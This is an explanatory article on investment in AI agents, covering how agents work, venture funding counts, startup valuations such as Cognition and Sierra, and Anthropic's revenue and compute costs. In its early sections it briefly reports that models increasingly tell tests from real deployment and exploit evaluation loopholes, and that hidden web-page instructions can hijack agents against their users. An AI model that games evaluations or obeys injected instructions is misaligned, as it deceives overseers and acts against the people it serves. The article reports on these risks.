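# Investment in AI agents as a direction for general-purpose AI

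## What AI agents are and how investment in them is counted

An AI agent is an AI model that a developer has set up to plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal, with little human oversight. The model is normally general-purpose, meaning it can do tasks as varied as summarising a contract, writing a program or describing a photograph. Most people first encountered such models through chat products such as ChatGPT, where a person types a message and reads the reply. An agent also carries out the work, for instance by running the program it wrote or filling in a web form.

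Commercial agents of this kind are recent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites two early products from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Operator, released in January 2025, worked a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, released in May, handled software engineering tasks. Hadfield and Koh write that economists had mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers were increasingly turning to systems that take a general instruction and enter into transactions themselves. Their example, taken from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. OpenAI's five-stage scheme of AI development puts agents at stage three and systems that could function as whole organisations at stage five.

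### From chat model to agent

A model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It processes text in small units called tokens, and developers usually charge for its use by the token. A chat model works this way, answering one message at a time and leaving any action to the user.

An agent needs more software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of a survey that 96 experts produced for governments, calls this software "scaffolding" and describes it as a thin layer. The scaffold gives the model tools, a memory and a loop. A tool is anything the model can request by writing its name and inputs in an agreed format: a web search, a browser, a calendar, a payment form. The memory is a record of the job so far, which the scaffold stores outside the model and feeds back in because the model retains nothing between calls. In the loop,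 the scaffold sends the model the goal and the record, carries out any action the model requests and adds the result to the record. It repeats these steps until the model's output signals that the job is done or the scaffold reaches a limit that the developer set.

The second edition of the same survey (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses trip planning as its example of an ordinary request. The model draws on what it has learned about geography, transport and food to generate an itinerary. A traveller who has to be in Lisbon for a two-day meeting and wants to spend less than €600 can read the itinerary, but she has to check that the flight exists, compare prices, enter her passport number and pay herself. If the model has invented a departure time, she finds out on the airline's website and loses a minute.

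With an agent, the same request starts the loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the budget and a list of tools. The model first outputs a request to search for flights on those dates, and the scaffold runs the search and appends the results. On the next pass, the model outputs a request to read the traveller's calendar. The calendar shows a meeting at nine on Tuesday morning, which rules out the cheapest flight, so the model selects a Monday evening departure. Over several more passes, it fills in the airline's form, then searches for a hotel and makes the payment. Perhaps twenty passes after the request, the traveller receives a confirmation number.

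The user saw none of the intermediate results, which is convenient but also a problem. If a task takes twenty steps, each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all twenty go right in about 36 per cent of cases (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 82 per cent. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, which raises their success rate above this estimate. But Bengio cites two studies in which models' error rates on longer reasoning problems rose faster than a constant rate per step would predict, which would lower it. Working on the web adds other risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, a pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that "hijack" an agent and turn it against its user's intentions.

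Agents appealed to developers partly because the extra software needed little computing power compared with training the model. Bengio describes a review of 16 ways to enhance a model after its main training, a family of techniques that includes scaffolds and tools. They generally took less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training run and improved the model about as much as a fivefold increase in training resources. The models themselves were also changing. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and Bengio treats this ability as an important step towards agents. A system that books flights needs a similar ability to notice a clash and choose again.

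Definitions of an AI agent share core features but differ in the details. In Bengio's definition, an agent makes plans, adapts through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, "with little to no human oversight". The glossary of the 2026 edition keeps the clause about oversight, drops the explicit mention of plans and adds the use of tools. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the designs of six leading developers, and found a persistent gap between the definitions and the technology. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets statistical standards, published a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, that sorts the features existing definitions cite most often. An accompanying article, *What agentic AI is and does*, says that the shared understanding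 of what qualifies is still evolving. These differences matter when adding up investment in agents, because the total depends on what counts as an agent.

### What the International AI Safety Reports found

In January 2025 Bengio listed among the key findings that many companies were investing in agents "as a potential direction for further advancement". Developers had improved their models for years mainly by training them with more data and computing power, and experts disagreed about whether this would overcome the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long computer tasks. Greater autonomy was one of several newer directions that developers were trying alongside the old one. The stated reason for the large investments was expected economic value, but none of these statements includes an amount of money.

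In Bengio's account, AI agents are both valuable and risky because their main purpose is to reduce the need for human involvement. This makes work faster and cheaper, but it also removes human checks. When a chatbot writes code, a person still runs, debugs and integrates it, and can catch mistakes while doing so. An agent does these steps itself, so more accidents can get through. Criminals can also use agents to automate scams and hacking. Agents could contribute to a loss of human control if their abilities advanced far enough, although there was broad consensus that the systems of the time could not pose that risk. Bengio also cited researchers' argument that if an agent can make long-term plans and distinguish a test from real use, good behaviour in tests may not show that it is safe.

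At the time, the best models with scaffolds succeeded at nearly 40 per cent of a set of 77 tasks, ranging from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models. Humans given 30 minutes per task succeeded at about the same rate. Most experts agreed that no system could carry out a multi-day project independently.

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that by the autumn some agents could plan and complete multi-step work, largely in controlled environments, whereas a year earlier agents had managed only small tasks in limited demonstrations. Companies were deploying them in limited ways for web search, software development and trip planning, with variable results.

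In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents were being used in many industries, including research, software engineering and customer service. They attributed the progress to the way developers combine models with tools, and reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Companies had also begun to publish common standards for agents, including one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for connecting agents to outside tools, and one from Google for payments. This suggests that the companies expected agents to work with other companies' systems.

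In January 2025, the concern about testing was still an argument about future advanced agents. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and it is uncertain how far it applies to agents in ordinary use. Still, it gives buyers and regulators less reason to rely on good test scores, at a time when companies are giving agents more to do.

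The same edition states that agents "cannot yet" perform complex tasks such as planning and booking travel. That claim relies on evidence from before December 2025 and is now dated. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The rise of AI agents* (Sandle, 2026) reports that office agents for research, scheduling and document handling already bring measurable productivity benefits, though practical constraints still limit their autonomy. Big retailers have embraced agents that shop for customers, but the technology experts in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* advise people to think carefully before handing over a credit card.

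### Four places where the money appears

Venture capital is the most visible form of investment in AI agents. Investors buy shares in young companies that build agents, usually on top of a larger developer's model. These deals are easy to count because they have dates, prices and named parties, but someone has to decide which startups qualify as agent companies. Bengio and colleagues give a broader figure of $33.9 billion for private investment in all kinds of generative AI in 2024.

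For the leading companies, spending on their own research and training is larger and harder to see. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power for one training run at the frontier costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. These runs are only part of research and development, which accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing and includes the simulated workplaces in which models are trained to act as agents. Companies seldom publish how much of this work is for agents in particular.

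Computing capacity means data centres, chips and the power to run them. Bengio and colleagues cite announced plans of $65 billion from Meta and $500 billion from OpenAI. Agents add to the demand for capacity because they run the model in a loop. Suppose each pass adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every time. Over twenty passes it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, whereas a single chat answer might have needed 2,000. Developers can store and reuse some of that processing, which reduces the computation but does not eliminate it.

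The last place is customers' spending on subscriptions and per-token charges. Strictly, this is income for the developers, not investment in them, but it is included because investors expect their returns to come from it. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the large outlays fail to generate revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would slow progress.

Adding the four figures together would count some money more than once. Suppose a startup raises $10 million from investors and pays $6 million of it to a developer for the use of a model, and the developer then pays $4 million of that to a data-centre company. This money would appear as $10 million of venture capital, $6 million of customers' spending and $4 million of spending on computing. The total would be $20 million, although investors put in only $10 million.

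### Run-rate revenue, recognised revenue and compute commitments

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, as it delivers the service. If a company earns $100 million in January, $150 million in February and $200 million in March, its run rate at the end of March is 12 × $200 million, or $2.4 billion. Its recognised revenue for the quarter is $450 million. A headline could correctly use either figure.

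The run rate suits a business that changes from month to month, because it shows the current pace of revenue long before the annual accounts do, but it cannot show that the pace will last. If March included a one-off order, or if half the customers leave in April, revenue for the year will fall short of $2.4 billion. No accounting standard sets the method, so one company may multiply its best month by twelve and another may use a quarterly average. The chart of AI companies' revenue in Bengio and colleagues shows outside estimates of annualised revenue.

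Recognised revenue is the more reliable measure, because accounting rules determine when a sale counts and auditors check the annual figures. For example, a customer who pays $1,200 in March for a year's subscription adds $100 a month to recognised revenue. The rules also make companies roughly comparable. But a fast-growing company's revenue for last year can be far below its current rate. Neither measure shows profit, and neither shows how much revenue came from agents unless the company reports its products separately.

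A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. It is good evidence of what a developer expects to need, because the developer is bound to pay. But most of the money has not yet been paid, some contracts allow the buyer to delay or withdraw, and the contract does not show what the computers will be used for. Commitments also run over several years, so comparing one with a single year's revenue is a mistake. An announcement is weaker evidence than a commitment, because a company can reduce a pledge without breaking a contract. OpenAI's $500 billion for its Stargate data-centre project, for example, is a pledge over four years, an average of $125 billion a year if all of it is spent.

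### Why no official statistic isolates agents

Investment in agents is hard to separate from investment in chatbots, partly because the technology overlaps. The same model, running on the same chips, can draft the Lisbon itinerary as a chatbot and book the flight as an agent. The only difference is the scaffold, the software around the model, which costs less than the model and chips. Chat products now also have web search and other tools, so the software doesn't clearly separate the two either.

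Spending that serves both chat and agents is what accountants call a joint cost, and joint costs have no single correct division. If a $1 billion data centre serves both, and agents account for 10 per cent of the sessions, 30 per cent of the revenue and 60 per cent of the tokens, then the investment in agents is $100 million, $300 million or $600 million, depending on the measure. Training costs are even harder to divide, because a company trains a model before anyone knows how customers will use it, and skills that it develops for agents, such as careful step-by-step reasoning, also improve the chat product.

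National statisticians are still working out how to count AI. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook behind figures such as GDP, makes AI a distinct asset for the first time. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) welcome more detail but stress that AI investments, inputs and outputs remain hard to value, especially when the inputs cross borders. In a column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Coyle wrote that basic facts are missing or incomplete, including which firms deploy agents and who uses them.

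Existing estimates use broader categories. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) devised a method for the OECD that sorts AI investment into skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. It multiplies national accounts figures for each category by an "AI intensity" coefficient derived from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. This gives usable comparisons between countries. The OECD article *Measuring AI investment* puts American spending on AI research and development at about €90 billion, against roughly €10 billion each for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. But the coefficient only estimates how much of an industry's spending concerns AI, so it can't be used to separate spending on agents from spending on chatbots.

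Other official figures are broader still. The British statistics office estimates that business investment in digital infrastructure rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024, a total that combines data centres, software and cables, according to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI's growth contributions questioned*. In the United States, Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks* quotes three Federal Reserve economists who complain that the national accounts have no dedicated category for AI investment. They add that American firms import much of the equipment and that statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a surge of spending on servers can have a much smaller effect on the growth figures.

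There are proposals to improve the measurement. Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests combining official surveys with usage data from AI companies, and later reforming the accounts to identify AI capital and services separately. Usage data would help a good deal, because the companies can see which requests come through an agent's loop and which come from a chat window. The most direct proposal comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, whose *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asks the US Census Bureau to survey businesses on how much of their 2025 spending on conversational or generative-language AI supported the use of agents. That would give a first official figure for customers' spending, though its reliability would depend on how the survey defined an agent. Spending on training runs and data centres would still need a rule for dividing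 it between agents and other uses.

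## Venture capital for agent startups

Venture capital is better documented than most other spending on AI. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, venture investors put $258.7 billion into AI firms in 2025. That was 61 per cent of the $427.1 billion they invested worldwide, up from 30 per cent in 2022.

AI's share of venture capital has grown in large part because investment in other companies fell. Investors put $257.3 billion into AI firms in 2021, almost exactly as much as in 2025, while their investment in other companies fell from roughly $550 billion to about $168 billion over the same period. Both kinds of funding fell after 2021, but only AI funding recovered, more than doubling from $123.6 billion in 2023.

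Most of the money went to a small number of companies. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73 per cent of the value, and the five largest totalled nearly $63 billion. The mean deal was $35.8 million and the median was $5 million. American firms received about 75 per cent of the total, while firms in the EU, China and the UK received 5 or 6 per cent each.

Other data firms report similar totals for AI as a whole. *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (The AI Economy, 2026) cites a Crunchbase figure of $211 billion, about half of all venture capital. Fortune (2025) cites PitchBook data showing that AI made up 64.3 per cent of American deal value by the third quarter, and notes that the definition of AI is "pretty broad".

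Estimates for narrower categories differ much more. The OECD counts $35.3 billion invested in generative AI firms in all of 2025, whereas Struta (2025), using S&P Global data, counts $73.6 billion in the first nine months. Struta's figure includes a $40 billion round for OpenAI, which is larger than the OECD's total for the year, so the OECD must have left at least part of that round out of the category.

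### Five counts of agent funding

Counts of venture funding for agents in 2025 range from $2.29 billion to $48.3 billion, or about 1 to 19 per cent of the OECD's total for AI. AIM Research's *Global Funding Landscape for Agentic AI Startups 2025* (2025) gives the lowest count, and *Best AI Agents Tools* (2026), from the online directory NeuronFeed, gives the highest. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the agentic AI market?* (2026) also gives a low count. The technology investor Prosus (2025) published a forecast with the data firm Dealroom. PitchBook analysts Zabelin and Allaway (2026) give the firm's count in *Agentic AI*.

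| Count | Funding in 2025 | Share of the OECD's AI total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM Research | $2.29 billion | 0.9% | Published on 10 November, before the year ended |
| New Market Pitch | $2.9 billion (50 deals) | 1.1% | Publicly disclosed rounds of companies whose core product is an agent |
| Prosus | $6.7 billion | 2.6% | Forecast from August 2025; includes older automation software |
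| Zabelin and Allaway | $24.2 billion (1,311 deals) | 9.4% | Companies selling agents for a defined market; excludes OpenAI and Anthropic |
| NeuronFeed | $48.3 billion | 18.7% | Includes some model developers and older software firms |

Whether a total includes model developers can change it the most. According to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026), OpenAI raised $41 billion in 2025, Anthropic $32.5 billion and xAI $12.8 billion. NeuronFeed includes xAI because the company offers agent products as well as models. If the directory recorded the same rounds as CB Insights, xAI alone would account for about a quarter of its $48.3 billion total. Zabelin and Allaway exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because, they say, such broad platforms would distort comparisons of company valuations. Including them would raise Zabelin and Allaway's total from $24.2 billion to about $98 billion.

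Coding tools have also drawn large investments. The OECD lists a $900 million Series C round in 2025 (startups label successive funding rounds by letter) for Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a program in which developers write code with AI help. AIM Research puts all Series C funding for agent companies that year at $655 million, so it can't have counted Anysphere's round. Including or excluding Anysphere are both defensible, because Cursor began as an editor in which a person makes the decisions, but products of that kind have since gained agents that work alone.

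Some counts also include the software and services that agents depend on. This adds little to the total unless large companies qualify. In New Market Pitch's *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026*, which covers the twelve months to June 2026, the tools that agents run on received just 5.7 per cent of the total. NeuronFeed's agent deals for 2026, by contrast, include a $5 billion round for Databricks, a large company that the OECD gives as an example of computing infrastructure.

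Estimates also depend on which rounds a source includes. New Market Pitch counts only rounds of at least $300,000 whose size is public, and only if agents make up more than 80 per cent of the company's activity. It counted 50 deals in 2025, while PitchBook counted 1,311. New Market Pitch also misses deals that meet its own rules. Its list for July 2025 to June 2026 omits a round of more than $400 million that the coding company Cognition announced in September 2025. Another of its lists, *All the fundraising deals in the agentic AI market*, has 31 deals averaging $30.8 million over the five quarters to the end of 2025. That comes to less than $1 billion, a third of what the publisher reports elsewhere for 2025 alone.

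Timing explains part of the remaining difference. Prosus made its $6.7 billion forecast in August, when it had recorded $2.8 billion for the first half of the year, according to Entrepreneur India's *Global Venture Capital Flows Into Agentic AI Startups Reach USD 2.8 Bn*. The forecast assumed another $3.9 billion by December. Prosus also described its $6.7 billion as 10 per cent of all AI funding, which implies an AI total of $67 billion, about a quarter of the OECD's, so a percentage from one of these sources is meaningless when applied to another's total.

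The established data firms have not agreed on a definition either. Crunchbase News selected agent startups using keywords such as "autonomous", "agent", "assistant" and "automate", which could also match self-driving vehicles and ordinary chatbots. CB Insights groups agents with "copilots", assistants that make suggestions while a person does the work.

PitchBook's estimate of $24.2 billion is the most useful of the five because it draws on a large database and comes with a definition of an agent close to Bengio's. By that estimate, startups selling agents for particular markets received a little under a tenth of AI venture capital in 2025. Their value is even more concentrated geographically than that of AI companies generally, with North America having 60.7 per cent of the companies and 95.6 per cent of their combined valuation.

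### Cognition and Sierra

Cognition sells Devin, an agent for software engineering. A customer describes what a program should do, and Devin plans the work, writes and tests the code, fixes errors and releases the result, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026). In July 2025, Cognition bought Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor.

Cognition's coding agent, Devin, had a poor start. After its launch in March 2024, a widely watched video argued that Cognition's demonstration overstated what Devin had done on a freelance job. Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2025), conceded in *Funding, growth, and the next frontier of AI coding agents* that Devin had been "a very junior engineer" for the most part. Wu put Devin's annual recurring revenue at $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly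 value of current subscriptions, a form of run-rate revenue.

Cognition's valuation then rose almost fivefold in a year. In September 2025 the company raised over $400 million at a valuation of $10.2 billion. Its *More Devins in More Places* (2026) announced a round of over $1 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $26 billion, with run-rate revenue of $492 million. In September 2026 the company raised over $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, amounts that its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), also published. SiliconANGLE reports that run-rate revenue was close to $900 million by then.

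Some of that growth came from acquiring Windsurf. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reports that Cognition's revenue rose from $37 million to $492 million in twelve months, a thirteenfold increase. But Wu wrote that buying Windsurf more than doubled recurring revenue, which suggests it was at least $146 million right after the purchase. From that base, the combined business still grew very fast, by a factor of at most about 3.4 by May 2026.

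Sierra sells software that companies use to build customer-service agents. CMSWire reports that these agents began with jobs such as tracking orders and resetting passwords, and now also handle insurance claims and mortgage applications. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, founded Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. The company raised $350 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to the World Economic Forum.

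In May 2026 Sierra raised another $950 million at a valuation of $15.8 billion, including the new money (Quartz, 2026). By Sierra's own account, its annual recurring revenue was $150 million and nearly half of the 50 largest American companies used its software (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round*, 2026). Sacra's *Sierra* estimates that recurring revenue had already reached $200 million in May and was $400 million by October.

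| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, September 2025 | Over $400 million | $10.2 billion | Over $146 million (derived from Wu's figures) | Under 70 |
| Cognition, May 2026 | Over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| Cognition, September 2026 | Over $2 billion | $48 billion | Nearly $900 million | About 53 |
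| Sierra, September 2025 | $350 million | About $10 billion | About $100 million (estimate for November) | About 100 |
| Sierra, May 2026 | $950 million | $15.8 billion | $150 million (company) or $200 million (estimate) | 105 or 79 |

Between May and September 2026, Cognition's valuation rose in step with its sales, staying at 53 times annual revenue. A valuation that high makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep multiplying, and hence a market much larger than the one for developers' tools or call-centre software.

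### Software budgets and wage budgets

Investors expect such a market mainly because agent startups sell finished work. Most business software carries a monthly fee for each employee who uses it, which limits the seller's income to a small amount per user. Zabelin and Allaway write that agents carry out whole workflows, "replacing human labor rather than augmenting it", and that their value depends increasingly on outcomes. A company could then pay for an agent with money it now spends on wages. In a presentation of its holdings, Prosus describes a group of them as agents to "augment and/or substitute labor", typically in white-collar jobs.

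In customer service, for example, Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* puts Sierra's price at about $1.50 per resolved case, roughly a tenth of the cost of a human agent. A hypothetical company whose 25 support staff handle 100,000 cases a year at $15 each would spend $1.5 million. Ordinary support software at $100 per person per month would bring its seller $30,000 a year. If Sierra's software resolved every case, Sierra would receive $150,000, five times as much, and the customer would save $1.35 million.

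The same calculation shows a weakness in the argument. The customer was spending $1.5 million, but the seller receives only a tenth of that. Measuring the market by adding up wages would therefore overestimate revenue tenfold, unless lower prices lead companies to buy far more of the service. Competition from other agent companies could push the price down further. When a customer pays only for resolved cases, the seller also bears the cost of the computing used on unresolved ones.

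Cognition fits the argument less well than Sierra does. Sacra reports that Cognition charges for Devin partly by the seat and partly by usage, measured in "Agent Compute Units". The usage charge grows with the amount of work Devin attempts, whether or not the result is good, so the customer still bears much of the risk of failure.

Prosus' *Deploying agentic AI at scale* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how much labour agents replace. It describes more than 60,000 agents that employees across the Prosus group had deployed. Of those meant to raise productivity, 82 per cent saved less than 20 hours a month, and another 17 per cent saved between 20 and 173 hours. A full-time month is about 173 hours, so about 99 per cent of these agents saved no more than one person's working time. Fewer than 1 per cent delivered the equivalent of thousands of hours.

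Staff built these agents for their own companies, and many were simple, so a specialised product such as Devin may do better. Prosus also invests in agent companies and has an interest in good results, which makes the modest figure for most of its agents more believable. An agent that saves 15 hours a month can easily justify a software subscription, but it does not eliminate a salary. The wage-budget argument therefore fails for the typical agent in this group, though the rare agents that do the work of a whole team could support it.

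### Older software under a new label

Part of the apparent boom may be existing products relabelled as agents. An established software company has good reason to call its product an agent when investors pay more for agents, and a loose definition lets it do so. Prosus and Dealroom include robotic process automation among their "AI agent enablers". This older kind of software typically follows a fixed script, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounts system, and stops working when the invoice format changes. NeuronFeed's directory of agent companies includes Notion, best known for note-taking software, and Tabnine, a code assistant founded in 2013.

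Funding for sales and marketing software fits this suspicion. PPC Land (2026), citing Crunchbase data, reports that startups in the field raised about $3.7 billion in the first months of 2026, with a disproportionate share going to AI-focused companies. That pace is roughly in line with the previous three years, when startups in the field raised about $8 billion a year, and far below the 2021–22 boom, when sales and marketing companies raised more than $20 billion in a single year. Total funding has stayed flat while shifting towards companies with an AI label, whereas one would expect it to grow if agents were opening up wage budgets in this field. New firms displacing old ones would produce the same pattern, though, so the data can't show how much of the shift is just relabelling.

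Relabelling a product as an agent inflates the funding counts and can also lead investors to overpay. If the product still makes suggestions to an employee and charges by the seat, its revenue comes from the software budget, so an investor who values the company as a replacement for labour has paid too much. Cognition and Sierra both started with agents rather than relabelling older products, but they compete with older companies that already have the customers. *Clash of the Titans* (Hernandez, 2026), a PitchBook analysis, treats the market as a contest between "AI-embedded incumbents" and "AI-native challengers". An incumbent that adds a real agent to software its customers already use threatens a startup more than one that changes only the label.

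### Suppliers that are also rivals

Agent startups also depend on a few model developers that sell agents of their own. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do much the same work as Devin, and a developer can run its own agent more cheaply than a startup that has to buy the model from it. If a startup pays the developer $6 for the tokens used in a coding job, and those tokens cost the developer $3 to produce, the developer can offer the same job for $5 and still make money, while the startup would lose $1 at that price.

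In *The Battle for The Agentic Enterprise*, the newsletter writer billshope1 argues that developers' pricing is best understood as an attempt to win "platform share", meaning that they accept lower profits now so that businesses build their operations around one supplier. This is an interpretation of the developers' behaviour. Cognition and Sierra didn't disclose in their announcements how much of their revenue goes to model suppliers. That share matters a great deal to the valuations, because a company valued at 53 times its revenue is valued at 106 times what it keeps if half its revenue goes to suppliers.

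Large technology companies bid for these startups, hire their founders, invest in them and use their products. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf before Cognition did, and when the bid collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's founders as part of a licensing deal. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, co-led Sierra's 2026 round. The chipmaker Nvidia uses Devin and has invested in Cognition, so some of Cognition's revenue comes from a shareholder.

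Cognition presents its independence as an advantage. It uses models from all the leading developers, compares them on more than 100 categories of software task, and tries to match each job with a model that does it well at a reasonable price. It has also begun to train its own models, and says one of them, SWE-1.6, is now the most used model in Windsurf. If one supplier raises its prices, Cognition can limit the damage by moving work to other models.

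The Prosus data partly support this defence. Most models were good enough for most of the group's agents, and only the most complex tasks needed the newest ones, although users disliked changing models once an agent worked. A startup that sells routine work can therefore choose among model providers. But Cognition's Devin may need the newest models for its hardest jobs, and the companies that make those models also sell coding agents directly to Cognition's customers.

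## Claude Code and Anthropic's share prospectus

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that competes with Devin. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes Claude Code's popularity with large companies to its support for multistep work at every stage of software development.

Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at about $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its release, and at over $2.5 billion in February 2026. Cognition reported $492 million in May 2026, more than two years after it launched Devin.

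Anthropic's total run rate also rose quickly, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and press reports put it at $80 billion in October. Claude Code therefore brought in roughly a ninth of the total in late 2025. Its share was similar in early 2026, when its $2.5 billion was 13 per cent of Anthropic's annualised first-quarter revenue of $18.9 billion ($4.73 billion for the quarter).

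These percentages leave out a lot of agent revenue. Companies such as Cognition run their own agents on Anthropic's models, and what they pay for tokens doesn't count as Claude Code revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers paying by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80 per cent. Some of that paid for chatbots and other non-agent software, so the share from agents is uncertain. Coding probably accounts for much of the heavy use. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code average less than $75 a month.

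### Checking the run rate against recognised revenue

Readers can check the run rates against Anthropic's recognised revenue. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the unaudited figure for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | Multiplied by four | Nearest reported run rate |
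|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | About $9 billion (end of 2025) |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | $80 billion (October) |

May is the middle month of the second quarter, so its run rate should be close to four times the quarter's revenue. The two figures differ by less than 2 per cent, which is good evidence that Anthropic's run rates weren't inflated at that point.

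The October run rate of $80 billion a year is $12 billion above the third-quarter pace of $68 billion, but growth could explain the difference. Revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, and the October rate is equivalent to $6.67 billion a month. To reach that level, revenue would have had to grow by about 9 per cent a month from mid-August to mid-October. It grew by about 14 per cent a month between the second and third quarters, so $80 billion is plausible even if growth slowed. Still, $68 billion is the safer figure to compare with costs because it is based on revenue Anthropic has booked.

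Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 per cent from the second to the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the cause, customers move their spending between developers within months.

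### Why agents use more computing than chat

Agents increase a developer's revenue partly because the model rereads the growing record at every step. Suppose the record starts with c tokens, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and some existing code, and each step adds a tokens. The model reads c tokens at the first step, c + a at the second and c + 2a at the third. Over N steps it reads N×c + a×N(N−1)/2 tokens.

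For example, a coding job might have c = 10,000, a = 2,000 and N = 50. Reading the starting material fifty times takes 500,000 tokens, and rereading the growing record takes another 2,450,000, for a total of 2.95 million. A chat model that answers one question about the same starting material reads 10,000 tokens, so the agent reads 295 times as much.

The total grows faster than the number of steps in a job, because the second part of the formula grows roughly with the square of that number. At 100 steps, the agent in the example reads 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as at 50. Developers can therefore sell much more computing per job as agents become able to work for longer.

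Caching reduces the bill considerably. When a model reads a token, it calculates intermediate values that it needs again to process later tokens. If the beginning of the record hasn't changed since the last step, the developer can store those values and load them instead of recalculating them. In the 50-step example, only 108,000 tokens are new (the first 10,000, plus 2,000 for each of the next 49 steps), and the other 2,842,000 are repeats.

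If the developer charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated tokens, the job costs as much as 392,200 tokens at the normal price. That is 87 per cent less than without caching but still 39 times as much as the chat reply. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the job costs $14.75 without caching and $1.96 with it, while the chat reply costs 5 cents. These figures leave out the cost of the text that the model writes.

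Cached values take up memory, so developers don't keep them indefinitely. If an early part of the record is edited, the cached values for everything after it can't be reused. A scaffold can also replace old parts of the record with a short summary, which reduces the number of tokens but may lose a detail the agent needs later.

Heavy use brings a developer more revenue under usage pricing, but only adds to its costs under a flat subscription. Anthropic earned 80 per cent of its first-half revenue from usage fees, so most of its revenue depends on how much customers use. But those customers also pay more as they use more, and Forrester reports that some have already cut back because of the cost.

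Better models can also reduce revenue per task. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. At that lower cost, customers have to run 67 per cent more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. So far, demand has grown far more than that. Third-quarter revenue was 1,127 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and most of that revenue came from token use.

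### Anthropic's profits and losses

Most of these figures became public because Anthropic decided to sell shares. On 26 October 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on 2 November and a further amendment on 10 November.

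Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the only profitable quarter among those it disclosed. It lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter and $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss to computing capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice. Over the nine months, the business grew very fast and came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

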